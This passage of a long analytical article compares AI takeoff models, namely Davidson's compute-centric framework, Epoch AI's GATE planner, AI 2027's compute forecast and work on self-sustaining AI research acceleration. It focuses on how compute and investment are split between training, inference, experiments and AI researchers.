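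Two numbers in Davidson's model determine how strongly research progress feeds back into further progress. Each doubling of cumulative research effort on hardware doubles operations per dollar about 5.2 times, an estimate Davidson based on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. For software, he uses 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Image-recognition data suggested 2.5, but he halved it because researchers get quick feedback on such tests and would probably improve more slowly on something nobody has done before.

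### The shares and the wake-up point

Davidson expected investment to stay modest until governments and large companies recognised what AI could be worth. He calls this moment "wake-up" and assumes it happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. His rule of thumb is that 1% of tasks is worth about $0.5 trillion a year, which puts potential output at wake-up at about $3 trillion a year. After wake-up in his model, spending and the shares of compute used for training and research rise much faster.

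The table combines the summary with the longer *Takeoff speeds report*. The starting values in the first, second and fourth rows are calculated from Davidson's estimates of the AI chip market, the largest run, world compute, chip research and world output.

| Quantity | Around 2022 | After wake-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world output spent on chips | about 0.02%, for AI chips | doubles every 3.6 years | 10% |
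| Share of world compute used for the largest run | 0.001% to 0.01% | doubles or triples each year | 10% |
| Share of world compute running AIs for software research | below its ceiling | rises quickly | about 20% |
| Share of world output spent on hardware research | about 0.08% | spending doubles every 4 years | 1% or 3% |
| Share of world compute for goods and services | the remainder | falls as the others rise | none |

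These shares are for the whole world, not a single developer. In the terms used for labs, the first corresponds to the buildout, and the second and third together correspond roughly to a research share. If the largest run uses 10% of compute and software research uses 20%, at most about 70% remains for goods and services, minus whatever hardware research uses.

Davidson gives inconsistent values for some of the entries. He says the largest run's share triples each year, but the 72% continuous growth rate he gives beside this amounts to a doubling. The ceiling on hardware research is 1% of world output in the summary and 3% in the longer version.

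To estimate the growth of chip spending, Davidson looked at how fast industries expand when demand is no obstacle. Revenue at the chip manufacturer TSMC had grown at 14% to 29% a year, and munitions output in the Second World War mostly at 20% to 45%. He also considered that a chip factory takes two to five years to build. He settled on 22% a year, which doubles spending about every three years. World output grows by about 3% a year, so the share of output spent on chips grows by about 19%. He described his estimates of investment growth as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

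At these rates, the share of output spent on chips would take about 30 years to reach its ceiling, and the share spent on hardware research about 20. The largest training run's share of compute could grow tenfold in two to three years. In a takeoff lasting a few years, the ceilings would therefore matter for how the world divides its compute but have very little effect on how much it spends on chips and hardware research.

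### One run of the default case

Davidson estimated that in 2022 the largest training run could have grown by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 before reaching 10% of the world's compute. He expected that factor to fall to between 10 and 100 by 2030, as companies scaled up their runs faster than the supply of chips grew. From 2030 until wake-up, the model keeps the largest run's share of the world's compute constant.

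After wake-up, the share rises to its 10% ceiling within a few years, and world spending on chips doubles about every three years. Hardware improves slowly at first because progress depends on cumulative research. Although research spending starts growing faster immediately, cumulative research takes more than a decade to reach the same growth rate.

In the default case, AI could automate 20% of tasks around 2039, when human investment still drives most of the progress. Ignoring bottlenecks, Davidson calculates that automation becomes a significant driver of software and hardware progress when AI does about 25% of tasks, and of chip spending when it does about 45%. By then the largest training run's share of compute cannot rise further, and automation provides most of the acceleration. AI could automate every cognitive task around 2044, about five years after it could automate 20%.

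In the full model, rising human investment alone would take about 12 years to cover the same distance, so automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast. The next table shows how growth speeds up, using each quantity's median doubling time across many runs with different settings, not the default case.

| Years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Software | Operations per dollar | World output |
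|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

The model's projected growth in world output is almost certainly too fast, because the model assumes that companies use new AI systems as soon as they exist.

### Why a low share leaves room for a fast rise

Davidson first calculated the effect of raising the largest run's share, leaving out automation. Effective compute in the largest run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is rising, and by about 0.4 once the share reaches its ceiling. If the gap is four orders of magnitude and a higher share can cover one of them, the other three take roughly eight years.

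The size of the gain depends on how low the share is when takeoff starts. The table applies the same two speeds to other cases.

| Room for the largest run's share to rise | Gap of 4 orders of magnitude | Gap of 2 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 5 years |
| 10 times | 7.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 100 times | 5.7 years | 2.9 years |

Raising the share gives a one-time gain that moves the world ahead but doesn't make later progress faster, except by bringing automation sooner. In Feldman's model, by contrast, a higher investment share raises the growth rate for as long as the planner keeps it. The chip share works more like Feldman's investment share, because higher yearly spending on chips keeps adding to the stock.

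A one-time jump in training compute matters most when the gap is small, because one jump can then close much of it. Davidson describes a large company or government buying most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and making the largest training run 100 times bigger. If the gap were also a factor of 100, that purchase would close it in less than a year.

Takeoff would therefore be slower if the world had already raised the share before AI became very capable, because the share could not jump later. Davidson doesn't recommend scaling up early to slow takeoff, because larger runs could trigger wake-up sooner and leave less time to prepare.

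### Which assumptions matter most

Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations, as it explains in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. One test changed each parameter from a cautious to an aggressive value while keeping the others fixed. Davidson concluded that takeoff speed depends most on the compute needed to automate everything, followed by the size of the gap. The next most important factors are the penalty for having many researchers work at once, the returns to software research, how much easier research is to automate than other work, how much the remaining human tasks slow research down, and how far extra thinking time can substitute for training.

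None of the seven is a share of compute or of world output. The largest run's share still has a strong indirect effect, because if full automation needs less compute, takeoff begins sooner, when that share is lower. A low share combined with a small gap is a main reason some of the simulated takeoffs last less than a year.

Davidson would be surprised if chip spending grew by less than 10% or more than 40% a year after wake-up. In the simple calculation, with a gap of four orders of magnitude and room for the largest training run's share of compute to grow tenfold, takeoff lasts about 8.6 years at 10% spending growth and 6.3 years at 40%. Takeoff lasts 10 years if that share cannot grow and 5.7 years if it can grow a hundredfold, so the share's room to grow matters about twice as much as the growth rate of chip spending.

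The share of compute used for software research has little effect early in the automation of that research and a large effect later. If research has the same bottlenecks as the economy, automating 20% of its tasks less than doubles its output, however many chips the AIs get. Automating 75% could multiply output by up to 64, given enough chips. A software feedback loop could begin at that later stage, with the AIs doing the research improving the algorithms they run on.

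Epoch AI also ran the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen settings. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, and 80% of results were between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median is shorter than the default five years partly because the gap can't be large if full automation needs little compute, which makes small gaps more common in the runs. Another version of the model, in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, has a median of 3.6 years.

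Davidson then adjusted for what the model leaves out. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump, and lengthened the other takeoff times by about 30%. His own median stayed at three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

### Shares set by assumption

The shares rise in the model because Davidson specified that they would. The model doesn't simulate companies deciding whether a larger training run would be profitable, and he calls its rules for investment before and after wake-up "hacky assumptions". If developers cannot earn enough from AI to justify the next run, the real shares will rise more slowly than the model's.

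Davidson's main defence is that money will not be the limit once the world sees how valuable AI is. When he was writing, nobody could have spent $100 billion on AI chips, because Nvidia's data-centre business sold only about $10 billion a year. He therefore estimated how fast the chip industry could expand rather than how much customers would pay.

That argument supports the path for chip spending better than it supports the split. A shortage of chips doesn't explain why the world would put 10% of them into a single training run instead of using them to serve customers, whose demand would be enormous if AI could do a fifth of all cognitive work. The later model *GATE* (2025) replaces the fixed paths with a planner who chooses the split. Davidson's approach has the advantage that anyone can see and change the assumed shares.

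### Bottlenecks

Davidson's model accounts for tasks that need machines, buildings or experiments, which cheap AI labour cannot replace. He guesses that if AI automated all cognitive work and the world had unlimited copies but no extra physical capital, output would rise about sixfold and hardware research would speed up about a hundredfold. Compute for experiments similarly limits software research. All these limits are guesses, and the hundredfold limit barely constrains hardware research.

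The model leaves out some other delays, such as collecting training data, changing how companies work and moving people to new jobs. Davidson expects delays to be short in AI research and chip production, because neither deals directly with the public. That seems reasonable for delays caused by paperwork and customer distrust, but AI research could still be slowed by the need to run experiments, which take up much of OpenAI's R&D compute.

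One objection in the LessWrong discussion of *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* concerned the chips needed to run AI workers after training. A commenter replied that, in the model's default settings, training the first AI able to do everything takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute than running one copy for a working year. Running a billion copies for a year would therefore take less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used for training.

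The reply holds only if training takes as much compute as the default assumes. Davidson also ran the model with a median training requirement of about 10^31 operations. If running each copy still takes as much compute as in the default case, a billion copies working for a year would use about seven times as much compute as training did. Customers and AI researchers would then compete for chips much more than in the default case.

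### Uncertain compute requirements

Nobody knows how much compute full automation would take. Davidson took his range of estimates from *Bio Anchors*, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra that compares AI training with the computation done by human brains and by evolution. In Davidson's simulations, the 10th percentile for the year of full automation is 2029, and the 90th is 2100 or later.

The gap is just as uncertain. People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, and extrapolating a long way from that relationship suggests a gap of one or two orders of magnitude. Judging by the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which took about 300 times as much compute, Davidson thought crossing the gap would take two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. If some tasks require training on work that lasts weeks instead of seconds, the gap could be larger still.

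The compute requirement affects both the date and the speed of takeoff. When Davidson lowered the median requirement by five orders of magnitude, the median year of full automation moved from 2043 to 2033, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. Kannegieter gives five arguments for longer timelines than Davidson's median in a review published with Davidson's encouragement.

A more basic doubt is whether AI will cross the range of human ability this quickly, since computers took decades to go from amateur to champion level at chess, Go and draughts. Davidson replies that investment in those programs grew more slowly, the programs did not help develop themselves, and skill varies less among paid professionals than among all players. He still lists this history as one of the best reasons to expect a slow takeoff.

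### The assumed paths and spending since 2023

Spending on chips has grown much faster than Davidson assumed. He cited forecasts that the AI chip market would grow 15-fold, from about $20 billion when he was writing to about $300 billion by 2030. By 2026, Epoch AI was using about $1 trillion as its baseline for yearly capital spending on AI. That includes buildings and power, but if even a third of it went to chips, the market reached the size forecast for 2030 four years early.

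Davidson's own analysis suggests why. He noted that AI chip output had been growing by displacing other chips, not by adding factories. AI chips made up $20 billion of the $550 billion in semiconductor sales, or less than 4%, so chipmakers could increase AI output many times over before they ran out of other products to displace. His 22% estimate describes growth after that point. AI's low starting share has therefore produced a second one-off gain, which the model treats mostly as ordinary growth.

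The cost of the largest runs has also risen faster than in Davidson's forecast. He expected it to go from about $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030, which implies less than $100 million by spring 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost roughly $390 million, and more than $100 million even with every input at the bottom of its range.

The largest run's share of world compute has also risen, but from a very low base. Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-4.5's final run used 0.06% to 0.3% of what the chips operating at the end of 2025 could do in a year. The share at the time of the run was higher, because the world had fewer chips then. Even so, the largest run's share could probably still grow at least tenfold before reaching Davidson's ceiling.

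That ceiling may be too low. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumes in its forecast that companies could gather 10% to 40% of the available supply for a single distributed run. A ceiling of 40% would leave room for another 0.6 orders of magnitude of growth, which would save about a year and a half in the simple calculation if the share rose fast enough to use it.

In practice, a developer's own supply of chips would limit a training run before Davidson's ceiling did. OpenAI had about 11% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so it would have needed nearly all of its chips for a full year to reach 10%, leaving almost nothing for customers or experiments. A run given a quarter of its compute would have used less than 3%. To reach the ceiling without giving up its other work, a lab would need a much larger share of the world's chips, or several labs would have to pool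 theirs.

Davidson's model also doesn't allow the largest training run's share of compute to fall, and it raises that share after wake-up. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because experiments had become a better use of chips for a time. The faster spending since 2023 has therefore gone less into one enormous run than the model assumes, and more into research and serving users.

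## GATE: a planner divides compute

Davidson assumed how investment and the compute shares would change over time. In *GATE*, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, an imaginary planner chooses them. The planner runs the world economy and makes every choice to maximize the benefit people get from consumption, now and in the future. Each year the planner decides how much of the world's output people consume, how much goes to chips and research, and how much of the world's compute to use for training.

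With Epoch AI's default settings, the planner spends about a quarter of world output on AI in 2025 and uses most of the compute for training. Real companies spend less than that on AI and don't use most of their compute for training.

### What the planner can buy

The planner divides each year's output into five parts:

world output = consumption + chips + hardware research + software research + other capital

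Other capital means buildings and machines that have nothing to do with AI. The three kinds of AI spending all raise effective compute. Buying chips adds to the stock, 30% of which fails or becomes outdated each year. Hardware research increases the computing speed each dollar buys, but only for chips bought afterwards. Software research makes every chip already in use more effective.

Research has steeply diminishing returns. If the planner doubles research spending, efficiency grows only about 10% faster, and each tenfold gain in software efficiency roughly halves the speed of further progress.

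The planner discounts people's future satisfaction at about 5% a year. With the default settings, an extra dollar is worth 1/28 as much to someone after they become ten times as rich.

### Training or inference

Compute has only two uses in GATE:

training + inference = effective compute

yearly increase in the largest training run = compute used for training

GATE's planner puts all the world's training compute into a single run and keeps enlarging it. Epoch AI justifies this assumption by noting that training budgets grow so fast that the latest additions make up most of the total.

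Training widens the range of tasks AI can do, and inference performs those tasks. With GATE's default settings, AI can do 10% of the economy's tasks until its capability matches that of a training run of about 4 × 10^30 operations. Each tenfold increase in operations after that adds about 15 percentage points, and at about 3 × 10^36 operations AI can do all the tasks.

Inference can make up for some missing training. In GATE, a model that uses 100 times as much inference on a task performs like one with ten times the training:

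capability = size of the largest run × √(extra inference)

The extra inference can go up to a factor of 100,000, which is worth about 316 times as much training.

Inference also determines how much work AI does. GATE measures this work in digital workers, each of which does as much of a task as one person:

digital workers on a task = inference compute for the task ÷ compute that one worker needs

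One worker needs 10^15 operations a year on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest, if the training run was large enough for the task. If the run was half as large as the task requires, each worker needs four times as much compute. The table applies these rules to runs of different sizes.

| Largest run, in operations | Tasks AI can do at the lowest inference cost | Tasks AI can do with extra inference | Operations a year for one worker on the hardest task |
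|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10% | 39% | impossible |
| 10^32 | 32% | 70% | impossible |
| 10^34 | 62% | 100% | 10^29 |
| 10^36 | 92% | 100% | 10^25 |
| 10^36.5 | 100% | 100% | 10^24 |

In GATE, a training run of 10^34 operations lets AI do every task in principle. But running 100,000 digital workers on the hardest task for a year would use as much compute as the training run, so people would still do most of that work. Further training reduces the compute those workers need.

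### Why inference alone is not enough

As in Davidson's model, the tasks that still need people limit how much AI can raise output. The next table gives the highest output possible with unlimited inference, relative to an economy with the same buildings and machines in which people do every task. The figures follow from GATE's production function with its default settings.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Output if workers can move to the remaining tasks | Output if workers can't move |
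|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 30% | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 3.1 times | 2 times |
| 70% | 7.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 45 times | 10 times |

Only training can increase the share of tasks that AI can do. At the start, when that share is 10%, the planner has little use for more inference and a strong reason to train, even though training adds nothing to output until the largest run reaches about 10^28 operations.

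### How the split moves

The planner compares how much a unit of compute would add to this year's output if used for inference with how much it would add to output in all later years if used for training. Once AI starts to take on valuable tasks, inference becomes worth more and training's share of compute falls.

A simplified case shows what happens later. Suppose AI can do every task, but only with extra inference, and the planner values each percentage gain in digital workers equally. If compute grows at a steady rate g, the best split is

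training ÷ inference = m × g ÷ (g + r)

Here r is the 5% discount rate, and m is the number of orders of magnitude of inference that one order of magnitude of training saves. GATE's default for m is 2, and Epoch AI considers values from 1 to 4 possible.

| Growth of compute a year | Training's share, m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49% | 66% | 79% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% | 76% |
| 5% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
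| 2% | 22% | 36% | 53% |

When compute grows quickly, the result is close to the cost-minimising rule for a single model, which gives training two thirds of compute at m = 2 and half at m = 1. Training's share is therefore sensitive to m, an exchange rate that nobody has measured well for frontier models. Training's share also stays high long after AI can do every task, as long as compute keeps growing fast.

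Once the largest training run reaches 10^36.5 operations, the planner stops training and uses all compute for inference, because more training would neither add tasks nor reduce the compute any task needs. This result depends on GATE's assumption that nothing a model has learned goes out of date.

### Why the planner invests so much

Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do all of their work. Potlogea and Ho (2025) argue in *AI and explosive growth redux* that a gain this large can justify enormous spending just to reach full automation sooner.

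By GATE's measure of satisfaction, and ignoring discounting, cutting everyone's consumption by a quarter for one year is worthwhile to the planner if it makes a world in which people consume ten times as much arrive just two and a half months sooner.

The planner also has advantages that no company has. It counts every benefit to every person, whereas a developer counts only what it can charge for. It can use all of the world's savings without persuading a lender, and it knows from the start how much compute each task will need. GATE also lets AI without a body replace people in every job, including jobs that would need robots. In its announcement of *GATE*, Epoch AI cites this last assumption as one that leads to unrealistic results, such as the planner immediately investing about 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, in AI.

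### What the simulations found

Potlogea and Ho report a slightly higher figure for the default run, $25 trillion in 2025, or 24% of world output. World output then grows by 23% in 2027. Growth passes 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI has automated 50% to 70%. Potlogea and Ho consider the 2027 forecast extremely unlikely. It also startled the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model.

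They then added obstacles, one after another. The first cuts the value the planner places on research to a tenth, because a company that makes a discovery captures only part of the benefit. The planner's initial investment barely changed, probably because the cut applies to hardware and software research but not to chips, and in GATE's default settings the world already spends about twice as much on chips.

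Uncertainty had a larger effect. Potlogea and Ho had the planner assume a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, however much compute it used. Together with the lower value of research, this cut initial AI investment from 24% to about 15% of world output. The planner learns whether the limit exists only when the largest run becomes powerful enough to pass the 30% mark. Full automation is always possible in GATE's simulations, so uncertainty can delay investment, but the investment is never wasted.

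The last obstacle stops workers from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones, which weakens growth because they no longer add to output. This assumption is deliberately extreme, since many people do change jobs. With all three obstacles in place, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. It still exceeds 30% a year around full automation.

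GATE also makes fast expansion expensive, and this applies in the default run too. If the planner adds a fraction g of the existing compute stock in one year, each chip costs

((1 + 2g)^4 − 1) ÷ (8g)

times its normal price. Adding 10% costs 1.3 times the normal price per chip, adding 50% costs 3.75 times, and adding 100% costs ten times. For very large expansions, the planner has to spend 16 times as much to add twice as many chips.

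Epoch AI's papers and posts on GATE don't report how the results change with other adjustment costs. Users can replace the exponent of 4 with anything from 3 to 5, which puts the cost of adding 100% in a year between 4.3 and 24 times the normal price. GATE's largest weakness is probably that a planner who pays enough gets the chips the same year, even though the paper cites data showing that a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. A planner who had to wait for factories could not usefully spend $25 trillion on AI at once.

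Actual spending has risen quickly but remains far lower. Epoch AI's baseline for yearly capital spending on AI in 2026 is about $1 trillion, while the planner would have spent about $25 trillion in 2025.

### Training at 90% or 40%?

To forecast how many large models developers would release, Kumar and Manning needed to know what share of compute goes to training. They found different figures in two sources, GATE and AI 2027's compute forecast. They read GATE's share from a graph in its interactive version. They took their baseline from the AI 2027 forecast but raised its 20% for the last year to 30% because they thought 20% reflected an aggressive scenario.

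| Year | GATE | Kumar and Manning's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 90% | about 40% |
| 2025 | 90% | 40% |
| 2026 | 70% | 40% |
| 2027 | 70% | 30% |
| 2028 | 70% | 30% |

The GATE figures are rounded readings of curves that the economist Ben Golub found too jagged in a review Epoch AI published. The exact year of the drop therefore means little.

Kumar and Manning point out that GATE divides effective compute, while their baseline divides physical compute. This can't explain the gap, because software in GATE improves training and inference equally, so the shares are the same for effective and physical compute. They also suggest that GATE's training share may include experiments, which their own 40% excludes. That could account for most of the gap. AI 2027 forecasts that in 2027 the leading company will use about 80% of its compute for everything except serving outside users, compared with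 GATE's 70%.

GATE does not model experiments, however, and its planner spends money but no compute on software research. Real researchers need chips, so a lab that copied the planner's 90% for training would have at most 10% left for experiments and customers combined. GATE's training share is best compared with a lab's whole research share. It is higher than OpenAI's 2025 share of about half to 60%, and for 2026 it is close to Anthropic's 73%.

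The 40% for 2024 is an estimate of what companies were doing, while the 90% is what an ideal planner would do. GATE's default is about 10^28 operations available in the first year. Giving 90% of them to training would enlarge the biggest run from 5 × 10^25 operations to about 9 × 10^27, making it roughly 180 times as large. No company could have done that, because none had more than a fraction of the world's chips.

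Competing firms repeat each other's training, too. In Kumar and Manning's data, the largest model of the year took 46% of the compute used to train notable models in 2020 and 15% in 2022. In GATE, the largest model takes all of the training compute. If five equal companies each trained their own model, the largest run would get a fifth of the world's training compute, and the share of tasks AI could do would be about 10 percentage points lower than under the planner with the same split.

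Competition for revenue and customers can also push a real company's research share up or down, but GATE doesn't include it.

Using GATE's shares changes Kumar and Manning's forecast less than one would expect. Training compute is more than twice as large in most years, but their median count of models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 rises only from 165 to 221. They print the same counts for a separate test with a different assumption, so one set must be a copying mistake. The counts probably belong to the GATE test, because the figure for 2024 doubles, as it should if training compute more than doubles.

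### Criticism and replies

Golub thought the model was an impressive achievement and recommended publication, but he doubted its assumption that AI and human work complement each other to a fixed degree. AI might at first handle routine tasks and make experienced staff more valuable, then later supervise or replace them. He argued that if the relationship changes as AI improves, many of the model's qualitative results could change too. *GATE* lists the same simplification among its limitations.

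He also asked why a larger model should need less inference, since the price per token is usually highest for the largest models. He guessed that a larger model solves hard problems more directly. GATE's formula works this way for difficult tasks, but it also lets a larger model do easy tasks with no extra compute. The paper acknowledges that a small model may sometimes do them with less, and expects the effect on the results to be very modest. That seems reasonable for easy tasks, because companies can train small models for them, but it does not establish that ten times the training compute cuts inference compute a hundredfold on hard ones.

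Golub objected that the planner limits the model's use for studying policy. Except where discoveries benefit others, he noted, a planner makes the same choices as a perfect market, but real governments tax and subsidise investment. He wanted to see how such measures would change the results. He also questioned whether the world does too little AI research, because companies ignore both the benefits to others and the risks of weapons, biological hazards and political instability. GATE's optional reduction in the value of research covers only the benefits. Its permitted values, from 2 to 20, always make the planner do less research than is best, so it can't represent companies racing to do too much.

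Potlogea and Ho respond to broader criticism of GATE by pointing out that it comes from both sides. Sceptics object that the model leaves out robots, market power and the time businesses need to adopt new technology. Some AI researchers object that it doesn't allow very fast software progress without matching economic growth, and that AI in the model doesn't speed up other kinds of science. Potlogea and Ho conclude that neither confident scepticism nor certainty about explosive growth is justified. They also warn that adding one obstacle after another could force the model to produce the answer its builders want.

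Errors in opposite directions may not cancel out, though, and GATE has already predicted far more investment than has occurred. Potlogea and Ho suggest that expected regulation, taxes on high profits and investors' caution may explain the gap, but they also accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That evidence is weak because the model's planner can buy any number of chips within a year and replace manual workers without building robots.

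In its guide to the interactive version, Epoch AI says that the outputs are not its own forecasts and depend on the chosen assumptions. It adds that the search for the best plan can go wrong, and advises users to change a setting slightly and see whether a surprising result still holds. Epoch AI lists a version with competing companies as future work. That version would be easier to test, because it would produce wages, interest rates and prices to compare with real ones.

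## AI researchers as a further claim on compute

GATE's planner uses inference only to produce goods and services. A real lab can also use inference to make its next model more capable, by having its current models write code, plan experiments and interpret the results. The split between serving and research therefore no longer matches the split between inference and training. The same request on the same chips counts as serving if a customer sends it and as research if the lab's own agents send it.

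### Renting out a model or putting it to work

When a lab uses its chips to run AI researchers, it gives up the revenue it could have earned by serving customers with the same capacity. If Anthropic had customers waiting in the first half of 2026, each dollar of compute it spent on internal agents could have cost it $6.84 in sales, its average revenue per dollar of compute used to serve customers. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, running the agents added almost no cost.

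The same difference affects how a lab should combine agents with experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models plan machine-learning experiments. An average attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282, of which at most $100 was for the GPU that ran the experiments. The rest was for tokens at customer prices, so the agents cost more than the experiments. At Anthropic's average serving cost of 15 cents per dollar of sales, the same tokens would cost about $27, and the experiments would be the larger expense. A lab with spare chips should therefore use agents more freely than a lab with customers waiting.

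Like other research, the work of AI agents deployed inside a company is useful only if it leads to a better model, and the agents need chips to run the experiments that produce one.

### AI 2027's forecast

AI 2027 projects how the leading AI company will divide its compute, and describes this part of its forecast as a best guess.

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
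| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 22% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 28% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Total, in H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 12 million | 15 million |

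The customers' share of compute falls because the company delays releasing its best models, which are more useful to it as researchers. Customers' compute still grows from about 80,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 2.2 million in the third quarter of 2027, but they get a smaller share of the new chips than before. In the last quarter, the company takes about 200,000 away from them, even though its total grows by 25%.

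In the forecast, AI researchers never get more than 6% of the company's compute, because with a larger share the company would have plenty of research labour but too few chips for experiments. By late 2027, that 6% runs about 600,000 copies of the model, and each copy has about nine H100-equivalents for experiments. Each employee had about ten in 2024, assuming the company had 1,000 employees. But a copy thinks at least 30 times as fast as a person, so it has far less experiment compute for the amount of thinking a person does in an hour.

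The forecast's starting values are doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 7% of OpenAI's compute in 2024. The forecast's 40% also covers training runs for unreleased models, but experiments probably still took much more than 4%. Some of the projected rise to 35% may therefore have happened before the forecast begins.

Later figures partly match the AI 2027 forecast. Its 28% share of compute for serving customers in 2026 is close to Anthropic's share of at most 27% in the first half of that year. OpenAI's serving share in 2025 was probably above the forecast's 30%. Spending has grown faster than forecast. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, compared with the $30 billion forecast for the leading company.

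### The AI Futures model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, released in December 2025 by the group behind AI 2027, puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, largely because it forecasts that AI will speed up research less before then.

The new model divides compute between training, experiments and automated coders in fixed percentages, so automating research cannot draw compute away from customers. One of its builders explained that the best split was hard to define. A lab that wants the strongest possible AI model at the end of the year should use all its compute for experiments until a certain date, then switch all of it to training. The ten-year example of a lab that first researches and then sells has the same kind of corner solution. The builder thought such deadlines unnatural and expected the choice of split to matter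 less than other parts of the model.

In the AI Futures model, research progress depends on how many experiments the lab runs multiplied by its research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The number of experiments depends on coding work and experiment compute. Once AI does all the coding, more coding helps less and less, because the lab runs short of compute for experiments. Better taste still helps, because the lab learns more from each experiment.

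The model's fastest takeoffs usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI capability faster than the last. This happens if a doubling of effective compute improves taste by more than it raises the difficulty of finding the next improvement. With settings chosen by one of the model's builders, it happened in 38% of simulations.

### When better AI speeds up its own improvement

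Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. AI that can do all AI research is not enough, because each improvement may make the next one harder to find. Their condition has three parts:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

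The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort that produces it. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which makes the return 1. They then use Epoch AI's data on compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which imply that doubling effective training compute adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which gives the threshold of 15% per point.

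Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from the Claude models. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive, but Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so they judge that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough.

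This judgement depends on how fast efficiency is assumed to grow. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all parts of AI development are counted. If research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and a gain of 7% per point is enough. The fourfold productivity figure would then meet the condition. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers, is only about 4% per point and falls short under either assumption.

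If a lab spends its research budget efficiently, the response of research effort to capability equals the share of that budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by γ, which measures how far more capable AI researchers can replace a larger number of them. Older measurements of the trade-off between training and inference put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. At the top of that range, AI researchers would have to take more than half of the research budget for this response to reach 15% per point.

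AI 2027's split for late 2027 gives AI researchers about 15% of the compute that they and their experiments use together. With γ at 0.3, the gain is only about 4% per point. A lab cannot fix this just by adding more AI researchers, because the efficient allocation also depends on how useful their work is without more experiments.

Revenue from serving users creates a second feedback loop, because it pays for more training, experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could make acceleration self-sustaining when the research loop alone is too weak. They did not estimate its strength, partly because they expect it to work more slowly than the research loop.

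The two loops may also need different abilities. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where success is easy to check, without improving much at the work customers pay for. Research would then speed up without faster revenue growth, and the lab would still need investors to pay for its chips.

### What the labs report about their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how much their models contribute to research. The companies measured these themselves, and both benefit if investors and customers believe their models are useful.

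OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. AI 2027 had assumed that AI researchers used 3% of the leading company's total compute throughout 2025, which looks too high for OpenAI unless most of its internal agents did something other than coding. OpenAI reported only the growth, so the share in July could have been 5% or 50%.

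Anthropic's figures cover output and judgement as well as productivity:

| Anthropic's measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Staff's own estimate of how much Claude raises their productivity | about 4 times |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | up about 8 times |
| How often Claude beat human researchers at making research decisions | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |

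Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and lines of code measure activity rather than useful work, since an engineer with an AI assistant can merge many lines that matter little. The decision test comes closest to measuring taste, but choosing well between options is only part of running a research project.

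### TasteVal

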